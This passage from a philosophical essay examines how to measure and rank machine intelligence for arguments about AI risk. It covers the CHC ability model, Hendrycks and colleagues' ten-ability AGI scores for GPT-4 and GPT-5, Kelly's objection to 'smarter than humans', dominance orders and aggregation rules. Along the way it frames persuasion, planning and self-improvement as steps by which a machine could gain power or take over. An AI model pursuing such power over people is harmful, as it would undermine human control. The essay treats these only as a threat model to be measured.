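Learning means getting better at something through experience. *Intelligence across humans and machines* (Da Silveira and Lopes, 2023) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence itself as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to what the system already knew and how much experience it had. Without accounting for prior knowledge and experience, a program that had seen a million similar puzzles would look like a fast learner when it solved the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues include the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number when told only whether each choice was right. For other subjects, a tester can replace the cards with patterns the subject can sense, invent a new rule each time, and count the trials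 before the subject follows it reliably. Learning matters to self-improvement because a machine doing research has to find out things that nobody could have taught it.

Memory means keeping information and using it later. Working memory holds information while you use it, as when you add up figures in your head, and long-term memory keeps it for days or years. In an n-back test, which measures working memory, the subject receives a stream of items and responds whenever one matches the item n places earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues use a version with sights and sounds at once, but any two kinds of input would do. For long-term memory, they ask a system to recreate a simple layout that it saw the day before. A subject that can't draw could instead pick the layout out of several similar ones.

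The tester also has to decide whether to allow notes. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems, then 30% on similar ones in a new session the next day. It might do much better if it could reread the first session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that relies on a long context window, which lets it take in a lot of text at once, because it can't store anything new. They argue that this fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a good reason to test the model without notes when looking for its weak points. But people keep notes too, and if a machine will have a filing system when it acts in the world, a forecast of its power should cover both together, because research, gaining influence and other long projects depend on memory.

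Communication means changing what another agent knows or does by sending it signals, and understanding the signals it sends back. A tester could show one subject, the sender, which of eight patterns hides a reward. The sender can transmit marks that have no agreed meaning, and both subjects score if the receiver picks the right pattern. They would succeed one time in eight by chance, so how quickly they improve on that rate shows how well they can establish a code. The test measures how well agents pass on knowledge. This is relevant to self-improvement because machines that share discoveries don't each have to make them.

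Persuasion needs a different test, because the listener may have reasons to resist. We could reward the sender whenever the receiver chooses a certain pattern, right or wrong, and reward the receiver only for being right. Persuasion can give a machine power, since even one without hands can get a lot done if people do what it asks. A machine that is good at sharing knowledge may not be good at persuasion. Machines of the same design could exchange knowledge by copying files and still be hopeless at talking a bank clerk into a transfer. A test of whether a machine can persuade people has to use people as the receivers.

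### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

This short list comes from asking which abilities a risk argument depends on. Psychologists built a much longer one, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, from the results of tests on people, mainly using factor analysis. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on other memory tests, but less reliably on vocabulary tests, factor analysis groups the memory tests together as signs of one underlying ability.

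The model has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as induction and vocabulary. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and verbal skill. The top level is the general factor, a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one test to do well on others. Da Silveira and Lopes show that communication ability appears in the model as a narrow ability under crystallised intelligence.

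The name suggests more agreement than there was. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had one theory and John Carroll had another, and McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, compares their union to "an arranged marriage". In 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint label, which made it easier to discuss tests that drew on both theories. Horn thought the general factor was only a statistical abstraction. Carroll believed it might reflect something biological but conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Despite this dispute, both approaches produced essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities, according to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*.

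Critics also say the case for the model is circular, because its supporters designed the Woodcock-Johnson test batteries around the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on those tests, accepts the gist of this criticism for the early years but thinks later evidence has made it moot. He cites an analysis of more than 3,900 people and six test batteries that supported the model's classification of all but one of 66 tests. This is decent evidence that the groups aren't a quirk of one battery, but weaker evidence that they are the right groups, because McGrew also reports that the model has guided the design of most major intelligence tests.

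### Ten abilities for machines

Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, adapted the CHC model for AI in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this with ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture |
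| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing clear text |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, understanding other minds, planning and adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it |
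| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images and video |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and musical judgement |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly |

Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with sample tasks, many of them from tests for people. Graders can use the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions, and two graders may reach different scores. Because companies sometimes train their systems on material close to the test questions, Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. They graded the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 and found that both were much stronger in some abilities than in others.

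Planning makes up a tenth of on-the-spot reasoning, and so 1% of the total score. Working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval count for 10% each. A system that scored zero on planning could still score 99% overall, while one with no memory could score at most 70%. Learning is split between storage and a 1% entry for adaptation, which includes the card-sorting test. Communication is split among reading and writing, hearing, speaking, and understanding other minds. Persuasion has no entry of its own.

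Using this total to predict whether a machine could take power would give very little weight to planning and persuasion. However, Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

The list leaves out motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. The separation is not completely strict, since the speed tests include drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse. The list also leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how. A well-educated adult doesn't usually know how to design a microchip or run a virology laboratory, so a machine doesn't need to either.

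That omission is sensible for a definition of human-level AI, but it matters for risk. Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic virus, one that can attack critical infrastructure, and one that can do all AI research without people. A machine could therefore start improving itself, or become very dangerous, even with a mediocre score on the ten abilities.

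### How finely to divide abilities

Theorists have counted different numbers of broad abilities, so ten has no special status. Cattell began with two, later theorists had eight to ten, and *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a recent version with 17, three of them unconfirmed. Some experts think there may be 20. Working memory has been reclassified from a narrow ability to a broad one. Carroll's model also included more than 70 specific abilities, according to *Giftedness*.

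Psychologists also disagree about where to draw the lines between abilities. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* reports that scores correlate more strongly when tests share a kind of material, such as words, numbers or pictures, and when they share a mental operation, such as memorising or reasoning. So we could group a test of memory for pictures with other memory tests or with other visual tests. The CHC model distributes attention over reasoning, working memory and speed rather than treating it as a broad ability of its own. Other psychologists treat it as a separate factor, and *How do we measure attention?* calls for work across disciplines to reconcile the two views.

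These decisions can change which of two minds comes out ahead. Suppose we score two minds out of 10 on four abilities.

| | Planning | Learning | Communication | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6.75 |
| Mind B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

Mind A has the higher average. Now suppose we split memory into five abilities, such as memory for faces, places, stories, numbers and procedures, and give each mind the same score on all five as it had on memory as a whole. A's average falls to about 4.9, B's rises to 7.5, and B leads. Neither mind has changed, but memory now makes up five of the eight abilities on the list instead of one of four.

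We can prevent this by giving the five new entries a combined weight of one quarter, but then somebody has to decide that memory as a whole deserves a quarter. Hendrycks and colleagues faced the same decision when they counted long-term storage and retrieval separately. If they had kept them together, as older versions of the CHC model do, there would have been nine equally weighted abilities, and long-term memory would have had 11% of the total instead of 20%. McGrew reports that theorists have since proposed the same split in the CHC model, so there is a case for it, but nobody proposed it in order to decide how much memory should count.

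Reynolds's own proposal shows how easily splitting an ability into parts can mislead. He objects that equal weights penalise a system with no long-term storage too little, because such a system can't build on its experience. But his illustrative alternative penalises it even less. It gives reasoning 14% and divides the same weight between storage and retrieval, leaving each with 7%. A system that was perfect apart from having no storage would therefore score 93% under his weights, compared with 90% under equal ones.

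How we split abilities still matters if we leave out weights and ask only whether one mind is at least as good as another at everything. Suppose Mind C is better than Mind D at planning, learning, communication and memory overall, but D is better at remembering places. With four entries, C leads on all of them. If we split memory into five kinds, C no longer leads on every entry, because it is behind on memory for places. If a broad score is an average of the narrower ones, splitting can remove this kind of lead but can never create or reverse one, because a mind that leads on every narrow entry must also lead on the averages.

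A shorter list of abilities puts more pairs of minds in a clear order, partly because it hides differences between them. For a risk argument, it seems best to split an ability when its parts matter to different steps. Persuading people and sharing data with other machines should therefore be separate entries, whereas memory for faces and memory for stories can probably stay together.

### Where the list comes from

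A list taken from human psychology has the advantage of predating the arguments about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims about AGI, argues that the CHC list is valuable because nobody can narrow it after seeing how a system performs without openly revising it. A company therefore can't quietly drop the abilities its product lacks and declare success. Any grader, including the company, still has to disclose its discretionary choices. The list is also limited because a system that has many kinds of ability may not be able to transfer them to new conditions.

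We could instead start from tasks. To study whether AI could improve itself, for example, we could list the abilities that AI researchers use in their work, such as forming hypotheses, writing code and abandoning ideas that fail. We would then know how each ability bears on the argument. OpenAI's definition of AGI also starts from tasks, since it requires machines to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". But we might build the conclusion into the list, as we would if we included "outmanoeuvring governments" as a task.

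Social ability matters to arguments about risk because a machine seeking power would get much of it by dealing with people. Hendrycks and colleagues test empathy under common sense, recognition of facial emotions under vision, and understanding of other minds under reasoning, instead of scoring social ability separately. This avoids counting the same skill twice, but makes it hard to tell from the ten scores whether a system is good with people. McGrew mentions a proposal to add emotional intelligence to the CHC model as a broad ability, which would make social strengths and weaknesses easier to see.

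The case for including perception is more mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that poor visual reasoning limits what an AI can do in complex digital environments, and a machine that can't use a computer screen may have trouble taking over. But perception depends on sense organs as well as the mind. A brilliant mathematician who is deaf would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, yet few people would consider her less intelligent for being deaf. For a risk argument, it matters more whether a machine can get the information it needs by any route.

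### The objection that the list is too human

Human tests may be a poor guide to the abilities that matter in a machine. Factor analysis identifies abilities from how people differ, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Da Silveira and Lopes draw a related contrast between psychology, which was interested in individual differences, and AI, which set out to reproduce what people have in common. Almost every adult knows what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, so a psychologist would learn very little by asking, but Hendrycks and colleagues ask because a machine might not know.

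A machine might also have abilities that no person has. For example, it might run a thousand copies of itself and, at the end of each day, combine everything they had learned. Human tests don't measure this ability, but it could speed up research enormously. The sample questions are even narrower. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

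One reply is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, so we have to start with them. A better reply is that the claim "machines will exceed human intelligence" compares machines with humans, so we can't check it without testing the abilities that humans have. This justifies using a list of human abilities for the first step of the risk argument, but not for claims about self-improvement or power, where a machine's unfamiliar abilities could be decisive. We can add nonhuman abilities to the list, such as merging what copies of a machine have learned, but only those that somebody has thought of.

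### The objection from values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that no list of abilities is neutral. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, so calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. On their view, people who leave bodily skills out of a definition value the mental over the physical, and people who test machines one at a time neglect what groups can do together. Such choices can also influence which kinds of AI receive funding.

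Some researchers reply that a list of abilities is only a common language for comparing systems, and that nobody has to believe it captures what intelligence really is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this reply deflationary and answer that a common language always serves some purpose. The best list for measuring technical progress may not be the best one for assessing risk, and choosing a list for that purpose requires a view about which risks matter most.

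They are right about the choice of list, but once we have chosen one, whether a machine can recall a layout after a day is a matter of fact. Someone who cares more about unfair treatment by today's AI than about extinction can accept the result and still say that the test measured the wrong thing. So anyone making a risk argument should say which of its steps each ability is meant to support. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* asks for this disclosure, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because most people affected by AI lack the expertise to use it to develop their own alternatives. They want those people to take part in defining future AI. That is a serious point about who should decide what to build, but wider participation wouldn't by itself make an argument about superintelligence more or less sound.

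Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. Including it is a value-laden choice that directly affects the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then need the further claim that a machine could recognise that paperclips are pointless and still go on making them.

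## Ranking minds ability by ability

With a list of abilities, we can describe each mind by an ability profile, which gives its level on each ability. But a profile is several numbers rather than one, and an argument about superintelligence has to place a machine above people. Some critics think nobody can do this.

### Kelly's argument

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He objected to graphs that draw intelligence as a line, with a small animal at one end, a genius further along and machines beyond the genius. Such graphs treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that can always go up.

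Kelly compares this line with the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has about three billion years of successful ancestors behind it, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are. He then asks us to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, by intelligence. Zoologists know that these animals think in remarkably different ways, but have no single scale for ranking them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is dim in other ways.

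The comparison with evolution supports less than Kelly suggests. Living species have all been evolving for the same length of time, so we can't rank them that way, but their members can still differ in how well they plan or learn. The line-up of animals is a better argument because it concerns the abilities themselves.

The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* makes a similar complaint about Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. It says both seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are "totally-ordered in the mathematical sense", though neither discusses intelligence at any length. In a total order, for any two minds, either one ranks above the other or they are level, as with people's heights. The 2026 revision no longer includes this complaint in its discussion of superintelligence.

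The complaint is fair against anyone who represents intelligence as a line. But Bostrom's definition doesn't need a total order, in which every pair of minds can be ranked, because a machine could greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains even if most other pairs of minds had no ranking. A total order also doesn't require a single dimension. For example, a dictionary orders every word by comparing first letters, then second letters and so on.

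The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He has no firm view on whether intelligence has many dimensions, but argues that "smarter than humans" would still have meaning if it did. He compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, accurate hitting, powerful hitting and other skills. Every major league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, and so is a better centre fielder. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension.

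Kelly himself relies on comparisons of this kind. He predicts that no single machine will outperform us at everything we do, just as no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. That prediction can be true or false only if being better at everything is a meaningful comparison. It is hard to see what more a machine would need to count as smarter than us, though Kelly could answer that people mean something else by "smarter".

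A commenter on Felten's post raised a different difficulty. We know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them fairly objectively, but we may not be able to identify and measure the abilities that make up intelligence as well. Choosing a list of abilities helps with the first task, but we also need a way to measure each one in minds that have little in common.

### Measuring one ability in unlike minds

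A rat, a person and a computer program can't all take the same test in the same form, but we can arrange tasks by difficulty and find the level at which each mind's success rate falls to half.

For example, we could make the planning test with a locked door harder by adding doors, so that the subject has to fetch several keys in the right order. A rat might nearly always succeed with one door, succeed half the time with two and almost never succeed with four. A program's success rate in a simulated version might not drop to half until there were nine doors. We could then say the program is better than the rat at this kind of planning, even though the rat runs down corridors and the program outputs numbers.

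A common way to describe the decline in success is the logistic formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

- $d$ is the difficulty of the task.
- $\theta$ (theta) is the subject's ability, on the same scale as difficulty.
- $a$ is a positive number that sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder.
- $e$ is a constant, about 2.718.

When the difficulty equals the subject's ability, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. If $\theta$ is 4 and $a$ is 2, the subject has an 88% chance at difficulty 3, 50% at difficulty 4 and 12% at difficulty 5.

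The choice of one half as the success threshold matters when success falls more sharply with difficulty for one mind than for another. Suppose an erratic planner has $\theta = 5$ and $a = 0.5$, while a steady one has $\theta = 4$ and $a = 3$. The erratic planner has the higher ability by the formula, but at difficulty 2 it succeeds only 82% of the time, against nearly 100% for the steady planner. If ability were defined as the difficulty at which success falls to 90%, the steady planner would rank higher. That stricter threshold may be better for plans with many steps that all have to work.

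The formula also needs a source for the difficulty levels. Psychologists can estimate them from how many test-takers fail each question, but then a question's difficulty depends on who took the test. José Hernández-Orallo, who wrote *The Measure of All Minds*, has looked for measures that work across humans, animals and machines. In a 2017 post on the Cambridge Blog, he agreed with much of Kelly's view, calling intelligence "a conglomerate of behavioural features" and saying it has no gold standard. Unlike Kelly, he concluded that we urgently need better instruments for comparing minds, partly because we can't get far in discussing the dangers of superintelligence without them.

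In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) built an instrument for assessing language models ability by ability. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of the person or machine answering it, each on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, in one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the person or machine must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

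A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of people. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted a model's success against the level of demand and estimated its ability from the curve. This gives each model a profile of 18 ability levels that doesn't depend on how other models perform. An average score is much less informative. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on a popular mathematics test, but that doesn't indicate whether it will solve a particular problem, easy or hard. *Scales++* (2025), a paper by other researchers that proposes a way to choose smaller sets of test questions, uses 16 of the scales.

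Zhou and colleagues also rate features that affect a question's difficulty without changing the ability it requires. One is volume. A system that gets 90% of simple additions right, with independent errors, will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time, although each addition is as easy as before. Another is how easily someone could guess the answer. With four options, a subject who knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, so its success rate is higher than its ability alone would produce. A third is how unusual the question is, because a system may have memorised the answer to a familiar one.

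This method works only if tasks that are harder for one mind are generally harder for the others too. Zhou and colleagues point out that AI systems can solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. When success doesn't fall steadily as the rated difficulty rises, no single level marks the limit of the ability. The tester then has to look for something the ratings missed, or accept that the tasks measure two abilities instead of one.

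### Dominance

Once we can compare minds on each ability, we can define the relation in Felten's example. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Here are three made-up minds, scored out of 10.

| | Planning | Learning | Communication | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind E | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Mind F | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mind G | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

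E dominates F because it is better at planning and communication and equal to F at everything else. But neither E nor F dominates G, which is the best at learning and the worst at everything else. Dominance therefore gives a partial order, a ranking that orders some pairs but not others.

Being unranked is different from being equal. If E and F were each as intelligent as G, they would be as intelligent as each other, but E is plainly ahead of F. We have no grounds for ranking E against G, or for calling them equal, until somebody decides how much each ability counts.

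Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low, however high its third is. If tasks work like this, a dominant mind can do every task that the other mind can. In an unranked pair, each mind can do some task that the other can't. Only G can do a task that demands learning at level 9 and nothing else, and only E can do one that demands planning at level 7. This rule is an approximation, and Zhou and colleagues get better predictions from a model trained on the ratings.

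Dominance is attractive partly because it doesn't require us to compare a point of planning with a point of memory. The scales for each ability can also be crude. If we took the square root of every planning score, or stretched the memory scale, E would still dominate F, because dominance depends only on which mind is ahead on each ability. For the same reason, we can't use it to show that one mind is twice as intelligent as another. Felten adds that professional players beat him "by far" in every skill, and checking that claim would require a scale for each skill on which the size of a gap is meaningful.

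Dominance is also easy to miss when tests are imperfect. Suppose one mind is ahead of another on all ten abilities on a list, and the test for each ability has a 95% chance of showing the lead. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tests show it is only about 60%. A tester who found one slight exception would have to check that it wasn't a test error before concluding that neither mind dominates the other.

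### GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores in October 2025 that include a real case of dominance. They score each of ten abilities out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
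| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

GPT-5 is ahead on seven abilities and level on three, so it dominates GPT-4 on this list. It therefore gets the higher total under any positive weights. If we number the weights in the order of the table, GPT-5's lead is

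$$1w_1 + 4w_2 + 6w_3 + 7w_4 + 2w_5 + 4w_8 + 6w_9$$

Every term is positive, so the sum is positive too. Changing the weights can only change the size of the lead, so someone who objects to equal weights has no reason to object to this ranking. If we gave speed 91% of the weight and each of the other abilities 1%, GPT-5's lead would shrink from 30 points out of 100 to 3.

The ranking also stays the same under some changes to the list. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten abilities into 47 narrower entries, and GPT-5 is ahead on 18 of them and level on the other 29. Zhou and colleagues doubt that working memory and processing speed are useful ideas for describing AI systems. Without these two, GPT-5 is ahead on six of the remaining eight abilities and level on the other two.

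The ties are less secure, because the scores are coarse. Both models get 3 points for speed, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. A finer test might put GPT-4 ahead on speed, and then neither model would dominate the other. GPT-5 would still be better for nearly every purpose, so its failure to dominate GPT-4 would matter little.

These scores describe two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, as of 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still had no scores for later models.

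The table can't show a machine overtaking people, because each ability has a maximum of 10 points and full marks on everything represent a highly proficient, well-educated adult. On this list, such an adult dominates GPT-5, which reaches 10 only in mathematics and in reading and writing. A machine that did far better than any human could at best tie with that adult. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe current AI systems as far smarter than well-educated people on some specific tasks. The cap is reasonable for a test of whether machines have reached human level, but a claim about superintelligence needs scales that don't stop there, like those that Zhou and colleagues use.

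### How often one mind dominates another

GPT-5 is a successor to GPT-4 from the same company, so it isn't surprising that it is at least as good at everything. We can roughly estimate how common dominance would be among unrelated minds by treating each comparison as an independent coin toss.

Take two minds and a list of $n$ abilities, with no ties. The chance that the first mind leads on every ability is one half multiplied by itself $n$ times, or $2^{-n}$. The chance that the second leads on every ability is the same. Both can't happen at once, so we add the chances:

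$$P(\text{one dominates}) = 2 \times 2^{-n} = 2^{1-n}$$

| Number of abilities | Chance that one mind dominates the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 10 | about 0.2% |
| 18 | about 0.0008% |

Kelly's eight animals form 28 pairs. If their abilities were unrelated, we would expect dominance to rank about three or four of those pairs on a list of four abilities, and most likely none on a list of ten. Ranking all eight in a single line would be even harder. Even with only two abilities, the animals would have to fall in the same order on both, and because eight animals can be ordered in 40,320 ways, the chance of that is 1 in 40,320.

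Rankings by dominance are common only if a mind that is ahead on one ability is usually ahead on the others. Even that tendency may not be enough. If the generally stronger of two minds has an independent 90% chance of leading on each of ten abilities, it leads on all ten only about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance on each, it leads on all ten about 90% of the time. Dominance over a long list requires either very closely connected abilities or a very large overall advantage, such as a professional athlete has over an amateur.

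Kelly gives a reason to expect the opposite. He cites an engineering maxim that you can't optimise every dimension and have to make trade-offs, and argues that a mind that does everything will therefore lose to specialists. In the extreme case, every mind would have the same number of points to divide among its abilities, and no mind could dominate another because any point it gained on one ability would have to come from another.

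But trade-offs prevent one mind from beating another at everything only when the two have similar resources. A rich family and a family on a tight budget both have to choose between spending on a car and spending on a kitchen, but the rich family can still end up with the better car and the better kitchen. Similarly, GPT-5 may involve compromises, but it scores 57 points to GPT-4's 27. If machines can use far more computation and data than a brain can, the need for trade-offs doesn't show that they will remain worse than us at something. Kelly's prediction that specialised machines will beat general ones at particular tasks is more plausible.

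### Rankings with exceptions

Strict dominance has some implications that few people would accept. If the list includes memory for where one buried acorns, people don't dominate squirrels, so the two can't be ranked. Yet it seems absurd to say we have no grounds for calling people more intelligent than squirrels.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison of this kind in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another web page that accompanies their book. They agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar, or single number, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that a superintelligence could have limitations. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and there is still "a clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

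This reply covers cases that Felten's doesn't, because it lets the superior mind have weaknesses. Chimpanzees may beat people at some kinds of memory task, for example, without closing the gap. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how many such exceptions are compatible with a gap. Their evidence for human superiority also includes an achievement, the moon landings. Someone who defines intelligence as a cluster of abilities can't simply count the landings as part of it, though they may be good evidence of the abilities that made them possible.

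A natural way to allow for exceptions is to rank one mind above another if it leads on all but one ability. But this rule can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

| | Planning | Learning | Communication | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind W | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mind X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mind Y | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mind Z | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

W beats X on everything except memory, X beats Y on everything except communication, and Y beats Z on everything except learning. But Z beats W on everything except planning, so each of the four minds ranks above one and below another. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" could lead to the same problem if read as a general rule for ranking minds, because the exceptions can change from one comparison to the next.

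It is safer to decide which abilities matter before comparing any minds. If remembering where acorns are buried is irrelevant to the question, we can take it off the list and require strict dominance on the rest. People might then dominate squirrels, and the ranking can't go in a circle because the same list applies to every pair. Whoever removes an ability should be able to explain why it doesn't matter without mentioning the machine they want to rank.

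### What is left of Kelly's argument

Kelly is right that we shouldn't expect to rank all minds in a single order. Many pairs of minds are unranked, just as there may be no answer to whether Tyson or Schwarzenegger is stronger. "Smarter than humans" is incomplete until we know which abilities the speaker means. Kelly adds that we have yet to discover many kinds of thinking. If so, a machine that dominates us on today's list of abilities might not dominate us on a longer one, although adding abilities could never make us dominate the machine.

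But that doesn't make the phrase meaningless. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 on a list of ten abilities, and this ranking doesn't depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity. The idea that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't rule out a machine ranking above people in the same way. Whether one ever will depends on what machines can do, and Kelly's trade-offs don't settle that.

Machines could be harmful even if none ever dominates us. Felten expects machines to surpass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. Suppose a machine overtakes people at research first, at planning ten years later and at comforting children thirty years after that. It dominates us only once it is better at comforting children, but it could have started improving itself when it overtook us at research. So a machine can be far ahead on the abilities that one step of the risk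 argument requires, even while neither it nor we rank higher overall.

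## Combining abilities into one score

Dominance leaves many pairs of minds unranked. Ranking those pairs too requires combining the entries of each ability profile into one score, which is called aggregation. Aggregation requires a scale and a weight for each ability, and a rule for combining the results.

Three made-up minds, scored out of 10, show how much these choices matter.

| | Planning | Learning | Communication | Memory |
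|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Mind B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Mind C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, because A is better at planning, learning and communication, while B has a far better memory. On a plain average, A scores 6.75, B scores 6 and C scores 3.

### Weights and units

The plain average gives each ability a weight of 25%. With other weights, A's lead over B is

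$$3w_P + 2w_L + 3w_C - 5w_M$$

Here the $w$'s are the weights of planning, learning, communication and memory, which add up to 1. If the first three abilities have equal weights, A leads as long as memory's weight is below about 35%. If memory gets less than 28%, A leads however we divide the rest, and if memory gets more than 38%, B does. So two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about which mind is more intelligent, because one gives memory a quarter of the total weight and the other gives it two-fifths.

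Weights also depend on units. Suppose a tester marks memory out of 20 instead of 10, so that A gets 6 and B gets 16. The plain averages are now 7.5 for A and 8 for B, so B leads. The tester has raised memory's share of the total to 40% without appearing to change the weights. Equal weighting is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide how much extra memory is worth as much as one point of planning.

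Intelligence tests for people usually put different abilities on a common scale based on how much people vary in each one. Being ahead of about 84% of people, for example, earns the same number of points on every ability. This can give odd results for machines. If people hardly differ in some ability, a machine slightly better than all of them would get an enormous score for it.

### Strengths that make up for weaknesses

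A plain average lets A's excellent communication make up for its poor memory. The extent to which a rule allows this is its compensability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, varies compensability with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s$'s are the scores on the $n$ abilities, and $p$ sets the compensability. When $p$ is 1, this is the plain average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for four abilities is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. When $p$ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of the scores' reciprocals. As $p$ falls further, the higher scores matter less and less, and in the limit only the lowest score counts.

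| Rule | $p$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 6.75 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 6.24 | 5.89 | 2.91 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 5.62 | 5.78 | 2.82 |
| Weakest ability | −∞ | 3 | 5 | 2 |

C is last under every rule, but the order of A and B switches when $p$ is about −0.7. Below that, A ranks behind B because its poor memory outweighs its advantages in other abilities. One extra point in any ability raises A's plain average by 0.25, whereas its harmonic mean rises by 0.74 with an extra point of memory and by only 0.09 with an extra point of communication.

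Fourati argues that a measure of general intelligence should penalise imbalance between abilities. He points out that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits what it can do. This is a good argument when a task needs several abilities at once. For example, a mind that plans a ten-week project well but forgets the plan after a day will not finish the project.

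But one ability can sometimes replace another. For example, A could use its skill at communicating to persuade B to remember things for it. A single strength can also be enough to make a machine a threat. If a machine is hopeless at most things but can design a dangerous virus, a score that penalises imbalance would make it look less worrying than it is. How much the score should let strengths make up for weaknesses therefore depends on what we want it to predict.

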